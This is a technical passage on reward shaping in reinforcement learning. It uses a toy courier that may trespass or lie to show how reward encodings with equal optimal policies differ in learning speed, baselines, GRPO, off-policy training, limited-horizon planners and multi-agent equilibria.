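*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) recommends that designers choosing among rewards with the same optimal behaviour make the gap in value between the best action and the others as large as possible, and keep the horizon short. Shaping doesn't change these gaps, so of the two criteria, only the horizon distinguishes A, B and C.

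Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as having a reward horizon of $H$ if an agent that looks only $H$ steps ahead would choose the right first action from any state that the best policy visits. The best plan must also outperform its rivals by enough, relative to the random variation in rewards, for the agent to detect the difference in a reasonable number of trials.

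Here is what the courier would expect from the garden and the street if it counted only the next one, two or three rewards from the gate:

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: garden, street | −8, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 8.1 |
| B: garden, street | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 8.1 |
| C: garden, street | −8, 8.1 | 1, 8.1 | 1, 8.1 |

Under C, the street scores higher than trespassing however many steps ahead the courier looks. Under B, the street doesn't score higher until the courier looks three steps ahead, and at two steps trespassing does. Under A, the street scores higher at one step and at three, but trespassing scores higher at two, which is why a second early crossing can undo what the courier learned from the first.

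A long horizon slows learning because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With four actions and certain results, there are four one-step plans and about a million ten-step plans. Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm that solves one short problem at a time, starting from the states it visits most. Its learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon. It also depends on the number of states that a good policy visits, which may be a tiny part of the map, but not on the total number of states.

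They then tried an ordinary Q-learner on a simulated two-legged walker, which took about 30 actions per run. They gave it a shaping reward after every action, or the average of that reward after every five or every fifteen. The walker reached an average distance of 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 runs respectively, and after 7,000 with no shaping. The order is as predicted, but the slowdown is much gentler than exponential. The design also mixes the effect of delay with the effect of less shaping, because averaging the rewards instead of summing them meant that longer intervals gave the walker less shaping in total.

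Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, look for savings in another place, the number of states the agent has to search. They start from the complaint that even the best general exploration methods may have to visit every state at least once. Their measure is regret, the total return that the agent loses during training by not following the best policy from the start. Suppose the designer has a rough estimate $\tilde V$ of what each state is worth, and a factor $\beta$ large enough that $\beta\tilde V$ never falls below the true value $V^*$. The algorithm uses the estimate to set the size of its exploration bonuses, and it caps its own value estimates at $\beta\tilde V$. It can then discard any action for which

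$$r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V(s')\big] < V^*(s),$$

since even a generous view of where the action leads can't match the best alternative. States that the agent can reach only through such actions drop out of the search. The main term of the regret bound then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, not of all states.

The result assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, but the courier example still illustrates the idea. Suppose the designer's estimates are exact and the algorithm multiplies them by $\beta$. With discounting, the algorithm values the garden at no more than $-8 + 9\beta$ from the gate, while the street is worth 8.1, so it can discard the garden for any $\beta$ below 1.79.

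The proof also limits how often the agent tries a bad action before dropping it. Ignoring logarithms, that limit is proportional to $(\beta/\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the action falls short in the inequality. With exact estimates, the garden falls short by 7.1 when $\beta$ is 1 but only by 2.6 when $\beta$ is 1.5, which makes the limit on trespasses 17 times higher. Vagueness about the value of a forbidden route therefore allows more violations, even when the best policy never takes that route.

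In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues found that the estimate helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. The estimate helped much less in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, because there was little to rule out.

These results do not transfer directly to encodings like A and B, because the algorithm never adds the estimate to the reward. It uses the estimate only for the bonuses and the caps, and the caps rule actions out. Potential-based shaping changes a Q-learner's starting values but does not cap them. So the theorem shows that the kind of knowledge a potential contains can shrink the search, but it does not guarantee that a shaped Q-learner will use that knowledge.

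### Potentials that mislead

Most designers have to guess at a potential, and the harm from a bad guess depends partly on the map. In an open grid, Gupta and colleagues could distort their estimates considerably before learning suffered, since an agent that avoids one path can take another. In corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor estimates along those paths impaired learning significantly. The courier's world is more like a corridor because it has one permitted route, and B's potential makes the other route look better.

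A misleading potential can also help at first and do harm later. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) tested several potentials on Mountain Car. One rewarded movement to the right, towards the goal, although the car first has to back up to the left to gain speed. Over the first fifth of training, the policy learned with this potential took an average of 379 steps to reach the goal, compared with 785 without shaping. Over the last fifth, it took 290, compared with 185 without shaping. Both learners would eventually reach the same policy, but a designer who compared them early would have picked the one that was worse by the end of the experiment.

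Exploration can't explain that result, because a fixed random policy drove the car throughout and all the learners trained on the same trips. The potential changed only how quickly information about the goal spread through the value estimates. A designer therefore can't remove an encoding's influence just by controlling exploration, for instance by having a safe hand-written policy drive the courier while it learns.

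Harutyunyan and colleagues reduced the damage by training with several potentials at once and choosing each action by a vote among the resulting policies. When the vote combined the rightward potential with one that rewarded height, the agent averaged 211 steps over the whole of training, compared with 310 and 283 for the two potentials alone.

Some potentials mislead even though they rank every state correctly. With a positive potential, a step earns a positive shaping reward only if the next potential is more than $1/\gamma$ times the present one, which is a rise of about 11 percent at a discount factor of 0.9. In encoding C, the courier moves from a potential of 9 to one of 10, which is exactly at this threshold, so the shaping reward is 0. If the second street square had a potential of 9.5 instead of 10, the courier would lose 0.45 for walking towards the door. Müller and Kudenko show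 that no smoothly varying potential avoids this problem for every small improvement, and that negative potentials have the opposite fault of rewarding small steps backwards. They propose potentials that grow exponentially with progress. Once the shift matches the starting values, the smallest improvement that earns a reward is then the same everywhere.

Choosing a good potential remains an open problem, according to *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024). *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan and colleagues) points out that trying several and keeping the best also uses up experience, since the designer has to test both the idea behind a potential and its scale. For a moral rule, that experience includes violations. A designer who tried A, B and C one after another on a real street would expect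 about 65 trespasses, 57 of them from B, before all three couriers preferred the street.

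## Predicting which policy a policy-gradient learner settles on

Those 57 trespasses under B come from a courier that learns with a table of Q-values. A policy-gradient courier that learns from the whole return after each trip would trespass equally often, on average, under A, B and C, because each route has the same return under all three and the way rewards are spread along a route doesn't affect its updates. The potential affects this courier's learning only through its value at the state where the courier makes its choice.

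### The potential as a baseline

When end states have potential zero, shaping lowers every full return from a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The policy-gradient update therefore becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[G - \Phi(s)]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Designers often subtract a number, called a baseline, from the return in this way to make the updates less erratic. A fixed potential has the same effect as a fixed baseline. If a learner already subtracts the right constant for its starting state, that constant absorbs the state's potential, as *PhysEDA* (2026) notes for a circuit-design program that always starts from an empty layout.

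A baseline doesn't change the average update, because its contribution is $\Phi(s)$ times

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

It does change what the learner does after each single trip. Take the courier at the gate again, starting at even odds with a step size of 0.1:

| Potential of the gate | Street return | Garden return | Chance of street after a street trip | Chance of street after a garden trip |
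|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in A, B and C) | 8.1 | 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 8.1 | 0 | −7.1 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | −1.9 | −9 | 48% | 61% |

In every row the parameter rises by 0.18 on average. But a trespass makes the next trespass more likely when the potential is 0, and an obedient trip makes the next obedient trip less likely when the potential is 10. A potential of 8.1, the gate's true value under the best policy, made learning easy for the Q-learner. With that potential, the policy-gradient courier learns nothing from an obedient trip, so it can improve only by trespassing.

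### Three ways to reward the truth

The effect is clearest when a choice ends the task at once. Suppose the customer asks whether the courier dropped the parcel, and the courier can tell the truth or lie. A designer might set the rewards for truth and lie to 2 and 1 (written 2/1), 1/0 or 0/−1. These encodings differ only in the potential of the state in which the customer asks, so they give the same best policy, the same ranking of all policies and the same gaps between them.

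Under 2/1, both rewards are positive, so the courier becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just said. Chung, Thomas and colleagues call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). Under 1/0, the courier learns only when it tells the truth. Under 0/−1, it learns only when it lies, and each lie makes it less likely to lie again.

Committal behaviour can reinforce itself. A courier that happens to lie first becomes more likely to lie again, and then has fewer chances to learn that telling the truth brings more reward. Whether it can keep lying permanently depends on how fast its action probabilities change.

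### A one-in-four chance of lying for ever

Natural policy gradient is a popular variant that adjusts each step for how strongly the parameter affects the policy. Near certainty, a change in $\theta$ hardly alters the probabilities, so the method takes larger steps there. If $p$ is the probability of the truth, the method divides the ordinary step by $p(1-p)$, which gives

- after the truth, with reward $r_T$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r_T / p$
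- after a lie, with reward $r_L$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, r_L / (1-p)$

Start at even odds with a step size of 0.5, under the 2/1 encoding. The courier lies first with probability 0.5. That lie moves $\theta$ from 0 to −1, which raises the probability of another lie to 0.731. A second lie moves $\theta$ to −1.68 and the probability to 0.843, and a third raises it to 0.907. The chance that the courier lies every time, for ever, is the product

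$$0.5 \times 0.731 \times 0.843 \times 0.907 \times 0.944 \times \dots \approx 0.24.$$

This infinite product stays above zero because $\theta$ falls by at least 0.5 with each lie, so the chance of telling the truth shrinks exponentially. After ten lies in a row, that chance is about 1 in 365. The total chance of ending up a liar is somewhat higher than 0.24, since a courier that starts by telling the truth can still become one. After one truth it lies with probability 0.12, and a single lie then cuts the probability of telling the truth from 0.88 to 0.10.

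The average step is $+0.5$ under all three encodings, wherever $\theta$ happens to be. On average, then, the courier is always moving towards honesty, and by the same amount. Yet the outcomes differ:

| | 2/1 | 1/0 | 0/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of telling the truth | Truth more likely | Truth more likely | None |
| Effect of lying | Lie more likely | None | Lie less likely |
| Chance of lying every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
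| Average number of lies | Unlimited | 1.8 | 3 in the first 24 or so answers, then almost none |

The courier that only ever hears about its lies needs a few more of them before it stops.

The reward for telling the truth does not affect the 0.24, because a courier that always lies never receives it. The same figure therefore applies to trespass under encoding A, where the garden returns 1, and the street's return of 8.1 makes no difference. Any penalty above 0.9 makes the street the best route, but the garden's return stays positive until the penalty reaches 9. With a penalty between 0.9 and 9, the best policy obeys the rule, but a natural-gradient courier may still trespass on every trip.

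Chung and colleagues proved that the chance of permanent failure is above zero for any positive reward on the worse option, at any fixed step size. But with rewards of 1.1 and 0.1 in the example above, the chance of lying every time is below 1 in 100,000. They also simulated the 2/1 case, using a two-armed bandit (a repeated choice between two options) with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of 100 runs ended on the worse option after 200 steps.

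Shifting the rewards too far down causes the opposite problem, where the courier keeps returning to the truth without settling on it. With rewards of −9 for the truth and −10 for the lie, a single true answer lowers the courier's probability of telling the truth from 99 percent to about 51 percent.

### Half-truths and distant rooms

Researchers had long seen baselines as a way to reduce variance, the random spread of the updates, and had looked for the baseline that reduces it most. To separate the effects of variance from those of committal behaviour, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one a fixed amount above the minimum-variance baseline and the other the same amount below it. Both changes raise the variance equally, so any difference in the results must have another cause.

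They tried this with natural policy gradient on three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, which one could read as the truth, a half-truth and a lie. The starting policy chose them with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent. With 0.5 subtracted from the minimum-variance baseline, some of 15 runs settled on the half-truth. With 0.5 added, every run reached the truth, sometimes slowly. The unchanged minimum-variance baseline also led some runs to the half-truth. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability, while another baseline with more variance reaches the best option with certainty.

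The signs of the rewards again explain the result. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, in which case every half-truth gets a positive reward and makes the next one more likely. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, only the truth has a positive reward, so it becomes more likely at every step, whichever option the agent picks. A useful target for the designer of a moral rule is therefore to make the reward positive for the best permitted act and negative for everything else, but this requires knowing roughly what the best and second-best acts are worth.

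The theorems cover single choices. For longer tasks there are only experiments, and their results are less clear-cut. In a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, the agent starts in one corner room, the two neighbouring rooms hold goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room holds a goal worth 1. The farthest goal is still the best after discounting, at 0.87 against 0.54 and 0.27. With natural policy gradient, averaged over 50 runs, agents with lower baselines settled on a policy sooner, and often on a worse one. With 1 subtracted from the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more but never quite settled on the best route.

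With ordinary policy gradient in the same rooms, raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the change to the size of the updates, the agent with the higher baseline explored for longer and received less reward. They say they don't fully understand why the two methods gave different results. The sign of the rewards seems to be a good guide to how quickly a learner commits to a policy, but a much weaker guide to how well it does in a long task.

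### Ways out of the trap

Chung and colleagues prove that, with two options, the ordinary policy gradient eventually reaches the better one, whatever the baseline. After a lie, its step is $\alpha r_L p$, which shrinks as the truth becomes rare. A courier that has lied ten times in a row under 2/1, with the same step size of 0.5, still tells the truth 17 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent under the natural gradient. In their simulations, though, the ordinary policy gradient could stay near the worse option for a long time, so a designer with a fixed training budget may not notice that the learner isn't permanently stuck.

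Cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 also reduces the natural-gradient courier's chance of learning to lie every time from 0.24 to about 0.002.

A better remedy is to subtract the current policy's expected return, known as the state value. A courier that tells the truth with probability $p$ expects $1+p$ under 2/1, $p$ under 1/0 and $p-1$ under 0/−1. In all three cases, the reward minus this value is $1-p$ after the truth and $-p$ after a lie, so the encodings become equivalent. The same holds in longer tasks, because shaping lowers the return and the state value by the same $\Phi(s)$.

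*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The baseline works by slowing the learner down, not by reducing variance, which is unbounded with or without it. If an agent keeps drawing the same bad option, the chance of drawing anything else falls exponentially without the baseline, but only about as fast as $1/t$ with it. The $1/t$ rate is just slow enough to guarantee that the agent tries every option again.

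The agent can take a long time to start improving again. In one of their simulations, an agent with 20 options began with an 88 percent chance of choosing the second best. That option was worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.97 for the best, and the rewards were very noisy. The agent stayed near 0.95 for about eight million steps before improving. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true state values, whereas a real agent has to estimate them.

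Another remedy is to force the agent to keep trying every option, and to reweight the updates so that the forced choices don't bias them. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then finds the best option under any bounded baseline, as long as the minimum probability of each option shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. For a moral rule, this means forcing the agent to keep breaking the rule. If the minimum were $0.5/t^{0.4}$, for instance, the courier would tell around 210 lies in its first 10,000 answers just to meet the theorem's condition. A bonus for staying unpredictable (entropy regularization) has a similar drawback, since it keeps the policy from ever becoming fully honest.

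### Subtracting the group's average

Companies and researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly use policy gradients. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them. The learner subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a separate estimate of the state value.

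Suppose a group of four answers contains one truth and three lies:

| | 2/1 | 1/0 | 0/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Truth minus average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lie minus average | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The three encodings now lead to identical updates. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to imitate online shoppers, proves more generally that GRPO's updates stay the same when one adds a constant to all the scores or multiplies them by a positive number. The gradient can therefore be the same whether or not failure carries a penalty. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks the same property on fixed sets of answers.

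One drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that the size of the scores stops mattering when only two occur. In the courier's two-route world, penalties of 8 and 100 would produce the same updates, so raising the penalty would not make the courier more careful. The size matters again once the group contains a third outcome, such as going home, that ranks differently against trespassing under a penalty of 8 than under a penalty of 10.

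If all four answers are lies, every score equals the average, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing from them. If honest answers are rare, learning is slow. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the GRPO update for right-or-wrong scores as the direction that favours right answers over wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the share of right answers. That factor is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.1 when 1 percent are. A related method subtracts the average of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation, and its factor, $\rho(1-\rho)$, drops from 0.25 to 0.01 over the same range. Learners that write only one answer per question need a different baseline, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) lists a learned value estimate and running statistics for each question among the current options.

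The baseline still makes a measurable difference at this scale. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) had a model propose four strategies for each mathematics problem and write eight answers with each. They lowered the baseline for strategies that had done better than average and raised it for the others, without changing the rewards. Since the strategy is fixed before the answer begins, this resembles giving each strategy its own potential. The share of problems Qwen3-8B-Base solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 50.0 to 53.7 percent, averaged over four competition benchmarks, and its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 22.3 to 23.3 percent. A stronger adjustment in the same direction lowered the 16-attempt figure to 47.0 percent. The gains are modest, and ordinary GRPO without strategies scored 52.0 and 23.5 percent, so much of the improvement only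 recovers the performance lost by adding strategies.

### Learning from old answers

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the learner trains on choices sampled from its current policy $\pi$. Generating answers takes a lot of time and compute, so developers often train on answers from an earlier version of the model. The probabilities $\mu$ that produced those answers then differ from $\pi$, the sum $\sum_a \mu(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$ is no longer zero, and the baseline changes the average update.

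In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) derive the policy that a learner settles on when it trains on fixed data. Suppose the courier trains on a fixed store of answers, half of them true, until its policy stops changing. If all the rewards are positive and nothing is subtracted from them, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to its share of the store times its reward. Under 2/1, the courier settles on telling the truth two times in three and lying the rest of the time. Under 1/0, it always tells the truth. The designer can still bring the courier close to always telling the truth with 2/1 by replacing the store with fresh answers from the courier after each round. The odds of the truth then double every round, and the share of lies falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on.

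Under 0/−1 rewards, training on stored answers makes lies less likely without favoring any particular replacement. If the only options are a lie and the truth, the truth must become more likely, but a language model can produce countless other answers, most of them gibberish. When a model trains on its own current answers, this pressure fades as bad answers become rare, whereas a fixed set of stored answers keeps (re)introducing them. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on stored answers to school mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and −1. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most answers contained no readable result.

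Subtracting the group's average reward, which helped before, can also fail here. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH benchmark with rewards of 1 and −1 and eight answers per problem. Every 250 steps, they updated the model that wrote the answers. All seven runs that subtracted the exact average collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower trained more stably. Their theory predicts a sharp change when the baseline reaches the average. Below that point, the policy keeps a range of options, and at or above it, the policy generally shrinks to one. In a test with 100 options, policies whose baseline crossed that point settled on an inferior option and didn't recover after 40 rounds of fresh data.

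A low baseline makes a learner commit too early when it trains on its own current answers, but when it trains on old, stored answers, a high baseline does the damage. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets a slightly lower baseline as a form of pessimism, which keeps the model close to the stored answers and away from ones that only seem good because the data contain little information about them.

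Le Roux and colleagues make more use of wrong answers by reducing each one's weight as the model becomes less likely to give it, so the pressure against it can't grow without limit. With that safeguard, changing the baseline acts like changing the proportion of right and wrong answers in the data. If half the stored answers are right, a baseline of 0.8 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into 0.2 and −1.8, and the right answers then carry only 10 percent of the total weight. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was highest when right answers carried about 10 to 20 percent of the weight, and it fell markedly above 50 percent. Arnal's advice to emphasise successes seems to conflict with this result, but Arnal's learner had no such safeguard.

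The average can also mislead if the stored answers are all bad. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to avoid harmful text by deliberately sampling bad outputs and subtracting their average reward. The model learned to produce bad outputs, though not the worst ones. If a serious lie scores −3 and a white lie −1, the average is −2, and subtracting it gives the white lie +1. A higher baseline helped because it kept the milder bad outputs negative too.

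### Rewards for each step

A single score at the end of a long task doesn't separate the good steps from the bad ones. Developers therefore add process rewards, which score individual steps, and several recent designs compute these rewards as differences in potential. The shaping theorem guarantees that such rewards preserve the optimal policy only if each step gets credit for everything that follows it, but many language-model programs credit each step only with its own reward.

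*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model writes two tokens (word fragments), and the potential rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. The process rewards are therefore 1 and −1. If each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, the credits are 0 and −1. These are the negatives of the potentials before each token, so they don't bias learning. If each token gets credit only for its own reward, the model learns to repeat the first token and avoid the second, although the two together leave the potential unchanged.

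The choice of encoding affects the courier in the same way. Suppose a policy-gradient courier credits each action with only its immediate reward. At the gate, the street still has the higher immediate reward under A and C, but under B the two routes have the same immediate reward. The courier therefore can't learn the rule from B, because the gate is the only place where it could obey it.

Normalisation can amplify the effect of a small shaping reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave agents a small process reward for predicting what they would observe next. Because this reward was a difference in potential, it could change an episode's total only slightly. But the program standardised per-step rewards across a pool of up to 200 steps, from four runs of about 50 steps each. When nearly all the values in a pool that size are the same, a single outlier can lie as much as 14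 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.5 in a pool of four. The tiny reward dominated the updates, and the agents' behaviour collapsed. The theorem would not have covered this case even without normalisation, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions and so changed with its policy.

Some designers acknowledge that their methods borrow the form of shaping without its guarantee. *TACO* (2026), on models that use software tools, calls the theorem a "soundness argument" for its process reward, because the program normalises within groups and only approximates the potential. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also does not claim to preserve the best policy. It estimates the potential of a situation from the average return of all the runs in a group that passed through it, and credits an action by how much it raised the potential compared with other actions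 taken in the same situation. In a household task, for example, opening the right cabinet can earn credit in a run that later fails, but only if another run succeeded from a situation the failed run also reached. If every run fails, and only success earns a reward, all the potentials are zero and the method adds no credit.

Proof checking offers unusually reliable process rewards. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error receive one score, and the steps from the error onwards receive another. They interpret this as approximate shaping, where the potential is the chance of completing the proof. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 56.7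 to 59.2 percent on the MiniF2F benchmark but barely changed on ProofNet, going from 19.1 to 19.0 percent. They also tried crediting each step with all the rewards that followed, as the theorem requires, but gave this up because training became unstable.

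## Finding differences that further training does not remove

Most of the harm described so far is temporary, which is the best argument for treating encodings A, B and C as interchangeable. With a table of Q-values, endless exploration and step sizes that shrink at the right rate, a lone courier reaches the optimal Q-values under all three. The gate has potential 0 in each, so the estimates there settle at 1 for the garden and 8.1 for the street. The courier trespasses about 50 more times under B than under A while learning, but this happens only once, and the designer can run the training in a simulator, where trespassing harms no one. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point more generally: if a single agent is sure to converge, shaping changes only how long it takes.

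This argument assumes an agent that takes the whole future into account, learns alone, has a single best policy to find, can store any set of values, and is deployed in the environment it trained in. If any of these assumptions fails, two encodings with the same optimal policies can lead to different behavior no matter how long the agent trains. The natural-gradient courier that never stopped lying was an early example, in which the learning rule caused the difference.

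### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

Some agents plan instead of relying on a table of learned values. They use a model of the environment to add up the rewards of each possible plan over the next $H$ steps, take the first step of the best plan, and then plan again. Checking every plan to the end usually takes too much computation, so $H$ is often small.

The earlier comparison of horizons implies that a courier that plans two steps ahead trespasses on every trip under A and B, because the delivery by the street is one step beyond its horizon. Under C, it obeys. A courier that plans one step ahead obeys under A and C, but has no reason to prefer the street under B. These couriers already have a perfect model of their world, so more trips would teach them nothing.

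Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, explain what the potential does here. Over $H$ steps the shaping rewards add up to

$$\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every plan starts from the same state, so the second term doesn't affect the choice. The first term is an estimate of the value of the last state the planner considers, like the score a chess program gives a position when it stops calculating. Two steps along the street take the courier to the second street square, whose potential of 10 under C adds $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ to a plan that would otherwise look worthless. If every potential equals the true value of its state, the correction is exact, and a planner that examines every plan acts optimally at any depth.

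A reward function normally has two jobs, stating what the designer wants and guiding the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate them. The designer keeps a measure of success $F$, which scores the agent's whole history $h$, and looks for the reward function that leads this particular agent to the highest score:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\big].$$

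This is the optimal reward problem. Its solution can never do worse than using the designer's own goal as the reward, because that goal is one of the candidates. For a limited agent, the solution often does better.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions for a Q-learner that spent 10,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with two boxes of food. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before it escaped. Its score was the number of meals. The best reward function gave 0.7 or 0.3 for a meal and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box. With it, the agent learned to move back and forth between the boxes. With the best reward function that depended only on eating, it mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

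That second reward function gave 0.7 for each step with a meal and −0.005 for each hungry step. Changing the −0.005 to 0 would leave the optimal policies the same, because the task never resets. But the small penalty makes the agent's initial values optimistic, which helps it explore. The difference would fade over an endless lifetime, but the agent has only 10,000 steps.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested limits on an agent that more training time does not remove. Their agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer's goal was for it to eat as many as possible. They varied how many steps ahead the agent planned, and at each depth searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. The bonus helped a great deal at intermediate depths. It made no difference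 without planning, because the agent moved at random, or at depths of eight steps or more, because the agent could always see a worm within its horizon. Sometimes an agent with the adapted reward did as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

In a second version, the agent could plan as far as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square. The results, over 200,000 steps, were:

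| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Best combination of rewards | 74.5 |
| Able to keep track of where worms might be | 115.3 |

The agent whose reward exactly matched the designer's goal ate almost nothing, far less than an agent that moved at random. The best combination of rewards gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating.

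Such a reward is not a shaped version of the goal, and an agent without these limits might do badly with it. A designer can face the same choice with a moral rule. The two-step courier still trespasses under encoding B, which is equivalent to A. Raising the penalty from 8 to 10 lowers the value of its garden plan from 1 to −1 and stops the trespassing, but the resulting reward is not equivalent to A.

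A potential also can't correct every planning error. It adds the same amount to any two plans of equal length that end in the same state, so it can't correct a mistake about what happens before that state. Planners that sample a few possible futures instead of examining all of them make such mistakes throughout. In experiments with these planners, Sorg and colleagues found rewards that outperformed the best potential they could find. Searching for such rewards by brute force takes a lot of computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead adjusts the reward gradually while the agent is running.

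Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. This only slightly supports the case for swapping one encoding for another. A courier that looks three steps ahead obeys under all three encodings, but more practice does not make a two-step courier look three steps ahead.

### Couriers that learn side by side

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping does not change these equilibria. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, they are just part of the environment, and shaping lowers all of an agent's returns by the same amount, the potential of the starting state.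 A change of policy that didn't raise the agent's return before shaping therefore won't raise it afterward. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that for any addition that is not potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which of them the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which pays 9, and a risky one, in which both agents pick one of two actions. If their picks match, the payoff is 10, and if not, it is −10. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times:

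| Shaping | Outcome after training |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of runs, otherwise safe |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in every run |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | Safe in every run |
| Bonus for a mismatch, not potential-based | Mismatch |

The potential that favoured a mismatch could not make the agents settle on one, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium, but it permanently kept them from the best outcome. They settled on the safe option after about 10,000 rounds, whereas unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle on anything. A designer who looked only at the speed of convergence would therefore have preferred the harmful potential.

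The same thing can happen with the garden rule. Suppose two couriers leave the gate together, each with a parcel, and it takes two to lift a barrier near the end of the street. A courier that reaches the barrier alone has to end the trip with nothing. Each courier's return is then 8.1 if both take the street, 0 if it takes the street alone, and 1 if it goes through the garden. Both obeying the rule is an equilibrium, and so is both trespassing, since a courier that switched to the street alone would get 0 instead of 1.

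Both couriers learn from tables that start at zero, with a small step size, 5 percent exploration of the worse-looking route, and ties going to the garden as before. Under B, entering the garden brings no penalty at the gate, so both keep going there and soon find it profitable. A courier that then tries the street meets its partner there only one time in twenty, so the street is worth $0.05 \times 8.1 = 0.41$ to it, less than the garden's 1. Further training only makes these estimates more accurate, so B's extra trespasses continue, whereas they end for a single courier. Under A and C, the first crossing lowers the garden's entry in both couriers' tables, so they switch to the street at the same time. A courier on the street then meets its partner there 95 percent of the time, which makes the street worth 7.7, and both usually go on obeying.

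Shaping only one agent can be enough to change the joint policy, because its choices affect what the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. In that experiment, a shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

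A designer may also want each agent to care about the other's success, but this can change the game's equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. That may be what a moral designer wants, but it is not a faster way to learn the original game, because the players are now solving a different one.

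### Choosing between equally good policies

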